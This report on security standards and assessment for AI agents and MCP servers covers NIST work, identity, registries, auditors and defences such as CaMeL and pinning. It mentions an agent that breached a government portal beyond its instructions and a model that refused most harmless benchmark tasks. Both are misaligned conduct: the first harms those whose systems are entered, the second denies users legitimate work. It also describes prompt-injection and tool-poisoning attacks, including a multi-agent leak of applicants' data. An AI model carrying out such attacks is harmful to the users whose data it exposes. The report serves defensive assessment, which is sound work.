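CISA wants AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). In a CVE Program pilot, frontier AI researchers help assign identifiers. They should not assign one if untrusted input could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real importance for security. This would keep many trivial findings off the list, but the judgement can be difficult. LangFlow's designers, for example, intended it for local use, but OX found 915 copies on the open internet. The pilot also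 mainly covers flaws that AI finds in software, so it may add few records of flaws in the AI models themselves.

Reporting schemes for general-purpose AI fit the model's own failures better than CVE records do. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes one in which researchers would file a standard report with the developer, who would promise not to sue those who follow agreed rules. A shared centre would then pass the report to other developers whose models might have the same flaw. The report could give a success rate and test conditions instead of the version and fix listed in a CVE record. Sharing it makes sense because attacks often transfer between models, as Dziemian and colleagues found. Individual companies already accept some reports of this kind, but a researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models still has to contact each company.

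## What are standards bodies doing, and how quickly?

NIST proposed security controls for AI agents in August 2025 and plans to finish them in 2027. In the first twelve months of that work, MCP's maintainers revised the protocol twice. Even slow standards can save assessors from having to invent a list of controls and a test for every agent, but some kinds of standard go out of date much faster than others.

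### Specifications, controls, tests and certificates

A protocol specification defines the messages that programs exchange. The Agentic AI Foundation oversees the specifications for MCP and A2A. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published OAuth. Following a specification is voluntary, but a server that doesn't use MCP's message format won't work with MCP clients. Developers don't face the same pressure to adopt the optional safeguards, since a server without authentication still works.

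Security controls are measures an organisation should have in place, such as giving each program only the access it needs. NIST's main catalogue of controls is Special Publication (SP) 800-53, which is mandatory for US federal agencies and voluntary for everyone else. A test method is a set of instructions for checking a system, including which attacks to try and how often. In a certification scheme, someone confirms that a product, organisation or person meets stated requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes such requirements, and independent auditors check compliance with them.

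| Output | Who produces it | Example in late 2026 | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol specification | Agentic AI Foundation, IETF | MCP, version of 28 July 2026 | No, but programs need a common format to work together |
| Security controls | NIST and industry groups | SP 800-53; its additions for agents are still a proposal | SP 800-53 is, for US federal agencies |
| Test methods | NIST, among others | A draft catalogue of attacks on agents | No |
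| Certification | ISO with independent auditors; Agentic AI Foundation | A certificate for an organisation's management of AI; an exam for MCP developers | No, though a customer may insist |

NIST's frameworks are voluntary, but companies may find them hard to ignore. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises banks that the frameworks often influence what their supervisors expect and what buyers demand. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) expect courts to use a NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and insurers to use it when deciding whom to cover.

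### NIST's work since January 2026

On 8 January, NIST requested information on how to secure agents, how to measure their security and where existing methods fall short. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the responses would inform voluntary guidelines and the agency's testing. Comments closed on 9 March.

In February, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper on identity, meaning how a service can tell which agent is calling and on whose behalf. NIST asked companies how agents differ from other software, which standards they use and how much support they see for MCP. Comments closed on 2 April.

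NIST grouped these efforts under the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which it launched on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: helping industry write standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. The initiative's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), also promises security evaluations that consumers could use to compare agents. These evaluations would be the most useful product for a company choosing between two travel planners, but the page gives no date for them. In April, NIST scheduled listening sessions on barriers to using AI in finance, health care and education.

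NIST published its summary of responses to the January request, NIST AI 800-5, on 18 May. Most of what it has issued since then concerns incidents, identity and vocabulary.

These later documents use different terms because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence". An "SI agent" in a NIST document from October is therefore an AI agent, and CAISI is now CAISSI. NIST did not change its older publications, so anyone searching for its work on agents has to try both terms.

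In October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaks its operator's rules or security measures by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. The OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal seems to fit this definition. If a malicious hotel listing instructed a travel-planning agent to email a passport scan, the instruction would have come from an attacker, so a company would have to handle the case under its ordinary security procedures.

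NIST also intends to revise those ordinary procedures. It held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings on 2 November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to responding to security incidents, as future work.

On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a separate index for attacks on agents. Comments are open until 18 December. The taxonomy would help two assessors who find the same weakness report it under the same name, though it is not itself a test. In December, NIST (2026) also released a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework, whose first version dates from January 2023.

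### The missing controls for agents

NIST's project to develop control overlays for AI systems is the one most directly relevant to assessment, and it has progressed slowly. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of controls to one kind of system by selecting the controls that apply, filling in details and adding guidance. NIST published the concept paper on 14 August 2025 and proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents.

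An outline that NIST (2026) released in January shows what an overlay would contain. It covers predictive AI, such as programs that forecast when a machine will break down or screen job applicants, but several of its controls would also suit the travel planner. "Least privilege" would limit what the calendar token permits. "Configuration change control" could require someone to approve a change to a server's tools, and "impact analyses" could require an assessment of what the change might break. These controls are already in SP 800-53, so a company can apply them to agents today, but without an overlay it has to work out how.

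According to the same outline, NIST planned to publish the introduction and the predictive AI volume as public drafts by the third quarter of the 2026 financial year, a quarter that ended on 30 June. Four volumes on particular uses follow the introduction, the last of them on agents. NIST expected to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

NIST appears to have missed the first date. On 20 October, the main news on its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was the project's change of name. The page still listed the January outline as the latest draft and agents as "proposed use cases".

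NIST matches each attack in its 2025 taxonomy to controls. The November draft is a new taxonomy focused on agents, so NIST may have to redo some of that matching before it can write the agent volume. The delay could improve the volume, because an overlay based on the 2025 taxonomy might miss attacks that researchers have described since.

### What respondents agreed on

Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 930 organisations and individuals answered the January request. Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, describe just over 80 of the comments as substantive. Many of these came from companies that sell agents or products to secure them.

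*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, that security worries are slowing their adoption, and that the basic principles of computer security still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to give practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

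According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several trade associations took this view. They have an interest in it, since many large companies already have staff and paperwork for SP 800-53 and would have to start again with a new framework. Extending the existing frameworks could also speed up review, because an assessor who already checks companies against SP 800-53 could learn a few additions much faster than a whole new system.

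In its January paper on MCP, the Coalition for Secure AI lists 34 threats to MCP systems. It classes 19 as conventional, 8 as known threats that take a different form in MCP, and 7 as specific to MCP. Existing controls should therefore cover much of the list, although the count doesn't show which threats do the most damage. But the coalition also argues that existing frameworks assume components behave predictably, whereas agents let a language model make decisions that affect security. Adding "test for prompt injection" to a catalogue doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to decide how many test attempts are enough.

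Extending incident reporting frameworks to cover agents means changing them. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions of an incident do not fit cases where an agent had permission to act but still caused harm. Anthropic (2026) called the questions in NIST's request urgent. A new definition of a control incident appeared about seven months later, in a document aimed mainly at AI developers.

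Respondents also broadly agreed that a model's own refusals are not a sufficient defence. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one layer of ordinary, predictable software outside the model to enforce the rules. Their view agrees with the research on external monitors and output filters, and a standard could sensibly require such a layer.

### Where they differed

Some respondents did want new structures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposed a standard framework for deciding who gets access to AI with advanced hacking abilities, and a technical design for supervising agents while they run. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a CVE-like database of AI vulnerabilities. Their request is easier to justify than most because many agent flaws fit badly into CVE records.

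A more technical dispute concerned how to isolate agents. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued for running agents in virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The alternative is containers, which are lighter but share the core of one operating system, so a flaw in that core could let an agent escape. In an August blog post, NIST gave "a tightly controlled container" as an example of a safe place to run an agent. The post does not settle the matter, but a standard that required one or the other would greatly affect suppliers' costs.

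The trade association CCIA (2026) warned that rules written for one type of AI can do harm when regulators apply them to another. ACT, which represents app developers, similarly said that small developers may be unable to follow NIST's guidance if NIST writes it for companies with enormous data centres. The author of an open-source calendar server would be an extreme example of such a developer.

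The dispute over identity probably has the most money at stake. Many respondents wanted each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, and several offered their own technology as the foundation. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming system for agents based on domain names. Wallsten and Oh Lam see little danger at present that one company will dictate the whole framework, because the respondents work on so many different parts of an agent. But they warn that every other company will have to make its products work with whichever identity design NIST chooses.

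NIST has not chosen one so far. Its August post, *Back to the Future*, drew on the comments on the concept paper and recommended building on existing standards such as OAuth. It criticised several shortcuts, including giving an agent the user's own password. If the travel planner logs in to the calendar as the user, the calendar's records cannot show which of them deleted a meeting. A second post, Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

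A reader of the August post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. This is a fair criticism of identity standards as a defense against prompt injection. The travel planner could have a valid credential for sending email and still send the passport scan to a thief. However, good credentials would let an investigator trace the email to the agent and would limit how many other services the thief could reach through the agent.

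### The other bodies

The Agentic AI Foundation has the most direct influence on MCP servers because it controls the specification. It publishes major revisions first as release candidates so that developers can find problems before the final version. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explained the latest candidate a week before the final version was due and told readers to recheck the details afterwards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, says in its *NIST RFI Response* that it is a member of the foundation's working group on the governance of agents.

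In September, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) launched MCPA, the first official MCP certification. It tests whether developers understand the protocol's architecture, security and implementation. This could modestly increase the number of people able to review a server. But the certification doesn't cover the servers themselves, so a certified developer can still publish one that doesn't require a login.

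A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar limitation. The standard, which dates from December 2023 and was cited by several respondents, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can confirm that a travel company assigns responsibility for AI risks and reviews them regularly, but a customer could not learn from the certificate how often the company's planner obeys instructions in a hotel listing. The standard is also eleven months older than MCP, although this matters less for a management standard than it would for one about tools.

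OWASP's main contribution is its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of important risks now in its 2026 edition. Respondents cited it alongside NIST's frameworks. The list helps an assessor decide what to test but sets no pass mark, so two companies can both claim to have followed it after doing very different amounts of work.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 on 20 March, while NIST was still collecting comments on the same subject. An industry group can move faster partly because it does not have to consult everybody. NIST's guidance will probably carry more weight with courts and government buyers because of its wider consultation.

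The IETF is still developing Transaction Tokens, a specification for passing permission along a chain of programs, according to NIST's August post. Suppose the user's assistant asks a hotel agent to book a room, and the hotel agent asks a payment service to charge the card. Each step should carry a record of what the user authorised, and no step should gain more permission than the one before. For remote servers, MCP's maintainers recommend OAuth, which dates from 2012. Even if standards bodies work slowly, a fast-moving protocol can therefore use the standards they have already finished.

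### How long it takes

| Work | Starting point | Latest result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP revision of November 2025 | Previous revision, 18 June 2025 | Published 25 November 2025 | 5 months |
| MCP revision of July 2026 | Previous revision, 25 November 2025 | Published 28 July 2026 | 8 months |
| NIST's summary of comments on agent security | Request, 8 January 2026 | Published 18 May 2026 | 4 months |
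| NIST's report on AI incidents | Workshop, 14 May 2026 | Published by 2 November 2026 | 5½ months |
| NIST's project on agent identity | Concept paper, February 2026 | Two blog posts by 27 October 2026 | 8 months, unfinished |
| NIST's controls for agents | Concept paper, 14 August 2025 | No draft listed on 20 October 2026 | 14 months, unfinished |

The comparison makes MCP look slightly faster than it is, because its rows give the time between revisions and some changes must have been under discussion for longer. It also makes NIST look faster, because its two finished items are summaries of what other people said. If NIST finishes the controls themselves in 2027, they will have taken 16 to 28 months from concept paper to final version. At the pace of its last two revisions, MCP would change two to five times in that period.

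Publishing faster doesn't necessarily solve this. The Coalition for Secure AI approved its paper on MCP only six weeks after the November 2025 specification, which is very quick for a document of that kind. Less than seven months later, the July revision removed sessions, and the coalition's advice on protecting them became irrelevant to new systems. Its advice on giving tools as little access as possible still applied. Documents tied to the details of a protocol need revising whenever the protocol changes, while a general control such as least privilege can last for decades. But each assessor has to work out how to apply a general control to a particular agent, and an overlay is supposed to save that effort.

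### Too late or too early?

Critics complain that standards arrive after products have taken shape, and the history of MCP supports this. NIST's request for information came more than a year after the protocol's release, when developers had already built thousands of servers around a specification that made authentication optional. NIST says that early users of agents are repeating an old pattern of putting features before security. In reply to NIST's August post, the security company Atsign argued that people take these shortcuts because they are the quickest way to get an agent working, and wrote, "You do not fix that with guidance." Atsign sells an alternative, but its point is a good one, because a long document on safe credentials will not help much if copying a password into a settings file takes ten seconds.

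TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, made the opposite complaint to NIST, warning that premature requirements could "freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which work best. For example, if NIST had issued a rule in January 2026 on how to secure an MCP session, companies would have spent money on a feature that the maintainers removed in July. Worse, buyers using old checklists might have kept requiring sessions after that.

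TechNet prefers to specify results and let companies choose the design, as aviation regulators did with aircraft. This would avoid locking in a design, but the aviation example does not support the light regulation TechNet wants. Aircraft makers must prove to a regulator that they meet the requirements before an aircraft carries passengers. A rule that an agent must "resist prompt injection" means little until somebody defines the test, and the methods for testing agents are less settled than those for testing wings.

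That makes test methods the best candidate for early standards. A shared test doesn't prescribe how to build an agent, so it is less likely to lock in a poor design, and many buyers can use the same assessment. Suppose 40 companies want to use the same travel server and each would spend 20 hours reviewing it, or 800 hours in total. If an agreed test covered 15 of each company's 20 hours, one assessor could run it once and publish the results. Each company would then spend five hours on its own permissions and connections, reducing the total to 215 hours. Banks have a particular interest in shared tests because they already have to examine their suppliers. Two banking associations asked NIST for examples of how to validate an agent's security, which their members could adapt to the level of risk.

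The saving depends on buyers trusting someone else's result, and on the server staying the same until all 40 have used that result. A shared test can also become too easy if every supplier knows the attacks in advance, because some will train their agents to resist those attacks and little else. CAISI's AgentDojo experiment showed how misleading a result on known attacks can be. A better standard would specify the number of attempts, what the attacker knows and what the report must state, and leave each assessor to supply new attacks.

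## Which design changes would reduce the review needed?

A shared test lets many buyers use one assessment. Developers can save even more hours by designing agents that need less testing, mainly by enforcing limits in ordinary software rather than in the model.

Enforcing a rule in one shared program, rather than relying on each agent's model to follow it, can sharply reduce the hours needed for review. Suppose a company has 50 email agents, each with its own instructions and tools, and wants to know whether any of them would send private mail to a stranger. If only the model's judgement prevents this, testers have to attack each agent separately. At 10 hours per agent, that takes 500 hours, or 2,000 hours a year if the company changes models every quarter. If all 50 agents instead send mail through one program that refuses unapproved recipients, testers can examine that program in 20 hours,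 then spend an hour per agent confirming that the agent has no other way to send mail. This takes 70 hours, and the result remains valid when the company changes models. The agents still need tests for other faults.

### Narrow permissions and isolated execution

The simplest limit is to give an agent only the permissions it needs. An OAuth token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server should refuse a request that exceeds the token's scopes and name the missing scope, so the client can ask the user for it. Testers can check this by sending forbidden requests, without a language model.

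Permissions can still grow too wide. If a server does not initially name the scopes it needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. When the client later needs another permission, it requests the old ones again with the new one, so a token's permissions tend to accumulate. Assessors should therefore examine tokens that agents have used for several weeks as well as newly issued ones.

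Since July 2026, each request to a remote server has carried the tool's name in a header, outside the main message. Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that a company's gateway can authorise calls from these headers, so one rule could block a payment tool for every agent in the company. This works only if servers reject requests whose header doesn't match the message, as the protocol requires, so testers should try sending a payment call with a search tool's name in the header.

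Isolating a program in a container or virtual machine limits which files and addresses it can reach. Isolation does nothing against malicious text, so *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends combining it with checks on every action.

The program Progent makes such checks by comparing each tool call with a set of rules. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Progent cut the attack success rate for a small Qwen model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written for this defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging but cover one weak model and one attack template.

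Somebody also has to write the rules. Progent can use a language model for this, which saves labour but makes security depend on a model's judgement again. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on 60 long tasks involving shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. GPT-4o completed 53% of them without a defence and 7% with Progent, whose rules gradually blocked tools that the agent needed later. A person could write better rules for an agent with a narrow job, but would have to revise them whenever the job changed.

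### Pinning and signing tool definitions

Pinning triggers a new review when a tool changes. When a user approves a tool, the host stores a fingerprint, a short code computed from the tool's name, description and inputs. The host recomputes the fingerprint whenever the server sends its list of tools. If it has changed, the host disables the tool until someone reviews the new text. In the WhatsApp demonstration, this would have kept the malicious description of `get_fact_of_the_day` away from the model.

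If tool definitions were signed, as A2A already allows for Agent Cards, the host could check who published them. This would help when two servers offer tools with the same name, provided the host knows which publisher to expect. An attacker can also sign a malicious description, so a valid signature does not replace a review.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes tool lists a little easier to compare. According to its changelog, a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, and servers should return the tools in a consistent order. But none of the changelogs from March 2025 to July 2026 lists a requirement to pin or sign tool definitions, so host developers have to add these checks themselves.

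The main drawback of pinning is that people must also review harmless edits, and they may stop reading them if they have to approve every one. A company could require a person to review edits to tools that send data or spend money, and let a model screen the rest. Even then, pinning does not detect hidden changes in a remote tool's behaviour or cover the text a tool returns.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

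A more ambitious design, CaMeL, splits the agent's work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to Julie. The agent works in this order:

1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions but not the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the emails where the planning model cannot read them.
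3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary.
4. The software sends the summary to Julie.

Under this design, an instruction hidden in an email can make the summary false, but it cannot add a recipient. The design does not stop tool poisoning, because the planning model still reads the tool descriptions. It therefore works best together with pinning.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which a coordinator delegates work to specialists. They adapted 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and ran 949 attack cases per model. They also tested an extended version of CaMeL that keeps untrusted text separate when one agent passes work to another.

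| Model | Attacks succeeding, no separation | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL | Tasks done, no separation | Tasks done, CaMeL | Tasks done, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

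On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without separation, 0.2% with CaMeL, and none with the extended version. The task figures are from runs without attacks. Fable 5's are low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have associated the benchmark with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without separation and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL show why assessing each agent separately is not enough. In one demonstration, an attack succeeded even though all three agents used CaMeL correctly. One agent read job applications from a database, a coordinator had them summarised, and a third agent sent the summary to a recipient. The coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the third agent, which treated the whole message as coming from its user. An instruction hidden in the database then made that agent email the applicants'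 details to an outsider.

In the experiment, separation had a drawback for GPT-5.5 but no measurable benefit, because none of the attacks worked even without it. However, the experiment used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones could succeed. With separation, a reviewer can rely on the software that enforces the plan instead of estimating how often GPT-5.5 will resist each new attack. But the reviewer must check that software carefully, because CaMeL's current version can lose track of some indirect effects of untrusted data.

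The experiment also left out CaMeL's optional rules about where data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tested such rules in a similar design called FIDES. One rule lets an email leave only if every recipient may read the information in it. With GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 152 to none, while the share of office tasks completed fell from 75% to 59%. An ordinary agent that followed the rules but did not hide untrusted text from its planner completed 37% of the tasks.

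The result was zero partly because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A real developer would have to guess where attacks might appear. The rules can also make an agent less useful. Garby and Gordon (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's rules halves its usefulness on banking tasks. Their own agent, which always enforces its rules, completed about as many of these tasks as CaMeL does without rules and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

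### Secure defaults in development kits

Many developers build MCP servers with the same few development kits, so a safeguard in a kit can protect thousands of servers. For example, a kit could block a remote server that doesn't require a login from starting, unless the developer turned that protection off. Reviewers could test the kit once, then check each server's kit version and settings. The OX Security dispute was partly about whether MCP's kits should provide this kind of protection.

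MCP's maintainers have made such testing easier. A proposed change to the standard now needs a matching test before it can become final, and the maintainers score the official kits on these tests (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The rule covers new proposals, so older requirements may still lack tests.

Stricter defaults can break existing programs, and developers in a hurry may turn them off. A mistake in a kit affects every server built with it. A kit's defaults also cannot cover rules specific to one company, such as letting interns read the payroll but not edit it, so reviewers still have to examine each server's own permissions.

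### How MCP's authorisation rules changed

MCP got its first authorisation framework, based on OAuth 2.1, on 26 March 2025, four months after the protocol's release, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025). Three later revisions made it stricter.

According to its changelog, the Model Context Protocol's revision of 18 June 2025 requires clients to name the server for which they want a token. Servers must reject tokens meant for another server, so a malicious travel server could not use its token to access the user's calendar.

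The Model Context Protocol (MCP) revision of 25 November 2025 let clients ask for permissions step by step, according to the protocol's changelog. It also recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves, by publishing a description at a web address they control. Parecki (2025), who worked on the revision, highlights an extension that lets a company's own identity system issue tokens for MCP servers. Reviewers could then check many of a company's access rules in one place.

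The revision of 28 July 2026 addressed confusion between login services. The travel planner may use one login service for the calendar and another for flights. A dishonest service could trick the client into sending it a login code that the other had issued. Clients must now record which service they expect and compare it with the issuer named in the reply. They must also keep credentials from different services separate. But login services are advised, not required, to name themselves in replies. If a service doesn't name itself and hasn't advertised that it will, the client proceeds without the check.

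The July revision also deprecated dynamic client registration, which was behind many of the OAuth flaws that Zhou and colleagues found, but the feature still works for now. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes clarify established OAuth practice and introduce no fundamentally new concepts. Assessors who know OAuth can therefore test them without much retraining.

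Authorisation itself is still optional, as it was in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025).

### New work for developers, and old servers

The July revision removed sessions, which moved some checks to developers. A travel server that must remember an unfinished booking now gives the model an identifier, such as `booking_id`, which the model sends back with later calls. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to steal or plant such an identifier. The server's developer should therefore tie each booking to a user and check on every request that the token belongs to that user. A server without authorisation can't make this check because it has no verified user.

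Developers must make the same check for long-running tasks. Host developers also have new work, because servers can now supply interactive pages that the host displays in a restricted frame. Kale warns that an attacker could store a malicious script in such a page. Host developers can review the page templates in advance, but they also have to test that the frame confines any malicious script they miss. Kale describes these as possible attacks and reports no victims.

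New servers can adopt the rules easily, since four official kits supported them on the day of release. Anthropic was also adding support across its Claude products, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). These announcements do not show how many older servers have adopted the rules. Upgrading takes work, particularly for servers that relied on sessions, and it does not add a login to a server that never had one. The survey by Zhou and colleagues predates the revision. A new survey would have to try both the old opening message and the new request format to avoid missing servers.

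### An email agent with and without limits

Suppose an email agent can read all of a user's mail and send messages to anyone. A hidden instruction in one incoming message could make the agent forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. A safer version can still read everything but can only save drafts, which the user then sends. Software blocks any draft to an address outside an approved list.

| What to test | Can send to anyone | Drafts to approved recipients only |
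|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in messages and attachments | Hundreds of adaptive attempts for each harmful goal | A smaller set of attempts to produce misleading drafts |
| Leaks to strangers | Many wordings, including data split across several emails | Unapproved addresses in the To, Cc and Bcc fields |
| Sending without permission | How often the agent sends something the user did not request | Whether the mail service refuses to send when given the agent's token |
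| Getting around the limits | Any approval step the host provides | Attempts to edit the approved list or create a forwarding rule |
| What the user sees | Whether the record of sent mail is complete | Whether every recipient and the full text are visible before sending |
| Other connected tools | Every combination that could leak mail or trigger an email | Whether any other tool can send data out |
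| After a change of model | Repeat all the attack tests | Repeat the tests for misleading drafts |

The safer version needs almost as many kinds of test, but most of them have a clear pass or fail result. Testers can list every address field and read the code that checks each one. For the first version, they can only estimate how often the attacks they tried would succeed.

The safer version still carries some risk. A draft to an approved colleague could contain another employee's salary, and an approved mailing list could include outsiders. If the mail service has a single permission for drafting and sending, the MCP server has to enforce the restriction, and testers must check that the agent cannot reach the token directly. A developer who wants more protection can add the two-model design, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) lists as suitable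 for an email and calendar assistant.

### Do strict limits make agents useless?

Strict limits can make an agent much less useful. In the tests by Li and colleagues, agents using CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of four models, whereas undefended agents completed 10% to 60%. Every task required the agent to change its plan after reading something new. For example, a checkout page might display an instruction to log in first, which is legitimate but was not in the original request. CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, so it cannot add that step.

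Peters-Gill and colleagues report much better results because their tasks are more predictable. Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring a new plan. GPT-5.5 completed 84 tasks without separation, 71 with CaMeL (about 85% as many) and 64 with the extended version (about 76%). GPT-4.1 completed less than half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, which suggests that the loss shrinks as models improve. The trend is uneven, though. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 5 percentage points and Fable 5's by about 21.

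Separation is therefore a reasonable restriction for an agent that does predictable work with dangerous permissions, such as paying invoices that a company has already approved. It would remove most of the benefit of a shopping agent that has to respond to unfamiliar websites. That agent could still plan freely while software caps its spending and the user confirms each purchase. Li and colleagues did not test this compromise because they told their agents not to ask users for confirmation.

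## Who could carry out the assessments, and what would they need?

Software limits make an agent easier to check, but they don't remove the need for an assessor. An agent's developers have the best access to it but are the least independent, while most outsiders are more independent but lack that access.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Skill | Scale | Power to require repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
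| Developers and deployers | Full for their own parts, poor for other people's | None | They know the system but may lack security staff | Every release | Developers can repair, deployers can disconnect |
| Registries | Listings and public code | Some, though they benefit from having many listings | Mostly automated | Every listing | They can remove a server |
| Private auditors and certifiers | Whatever the client allows | Partial, because the client pays | Varies widely | Limited by price and staff | They can withhold a certificate |
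| Government institutes | Models that laboratories share | No commercial stake, but exposed to politics | High for models | A small number of tests | Little, unless a regulator acts on the results |
| Jointly funded audits | Public code | Fairly high, because no single client pays | High | Dozens of projects a year | None, though auditors often help with repairs |

### Developers and deployers

A developer can test every release and fix the flaws it finds without anyone's permission. OpenAI did this in 2026 when it attacked its own models with GPT-Red and used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. Few outsiders could afford the computing power this took.

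But a developer also decides what counts as a flaw. When OX Security reported that MCP's development kits run any command they receive, Anthropic replied that this was a secure default. Anthropic may have been right, but it was judging its own work. The Future of Life Institute told NIST that self-assessment is not enough, and that people with no commercial interest in a system should identify its risks.

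A company that deploys the travel planner knows which servers it has connected and what each token permits, but it usually knows much less about the model. The institute therefore proposes a mandatory "AI Bill of Materials", which would list a system's models, tools and outside agents, with their versions and known vulnerabilities. Assessors could compare old and new lists to see what had changed, but they would still miss a remote server whose behaviour changed without a new version number.

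### Registries

A registry can remove a server, which protects everyone who would have installed it from there. It can also make simple checks that individual users would not think of. For example, it could check for deleted or renamed GitHub accounts, which Li and Gao found behind 516 listings, or hold a listing for review when its remote address moves to a new host. To detect tool poisoning, it would have to store each version of a server's tool definitions, which MCP's official registry does not do.

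A public registry could screen listings in the way AWS and Cisco describe for a company's internal registry, and it might not need many people. Kraishan's census of the official registry implies about 58,800 new or updated listings a year. If scanners flagged 2% of them and a person spent four hours on each flagged listing, the work would require about three full-time reviewers, or 31 if scanners flagged 20%.

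A registry also needs somebody to answer reports. Li and Gao, for example, received no reply to their warning about the access tokens on mcp.so.

### Private auditors and certifiers

An outside auditor can examine a private deployment if the client agrees. Zealynx, for example, sells three days of a senior auditor's time for $1,500. The client chooses the scope and pays, so a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one.

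Published requirements reduce this problem, but they take time to write. The Cloud Security Alliance is adding an annex on catastrophic risks, such as the loss of human oversight, to its assurance programme, STAR for AI. Its *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) describes a four-phase rollout from June 2026 to December 2027, supported by the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. At its recent pace, MCP will go through two or three more revisions in that time. The annex sensibly concentrates on what assessors can test in production, but it targets society-wide harm and would not help much with a calendar token that has too many permissions.

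### Jointly funded audits

Some code is used in so many agents that one audit of it could benefit thousands of companies. In 2025, OSTIF spent $2.8 million on reviews of 49 open-source projects, or about $57,000 per project.

MCP's official development kits would be good candidates for auditing. At that average price, auditing four kits twice a year would cost about $456,000, or $11,400 each if 40 companies split the bill. Auditing 21,000 servers at the same price and frequency would cost more than 5,000 times as much. Auditing only the kits would miss mistakes in individual servers, and the auditors could not force the kits' maintainers to accept a finding. If they had reported the problem that OX found, Anthropic could have given them the same answer it gave OX.

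### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now called CAISSI) has shown that it can test agents well, notably in its 2025 AgentDojo experiment. Its work with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute on that experiment also showed that two governments can share scarce specialists.

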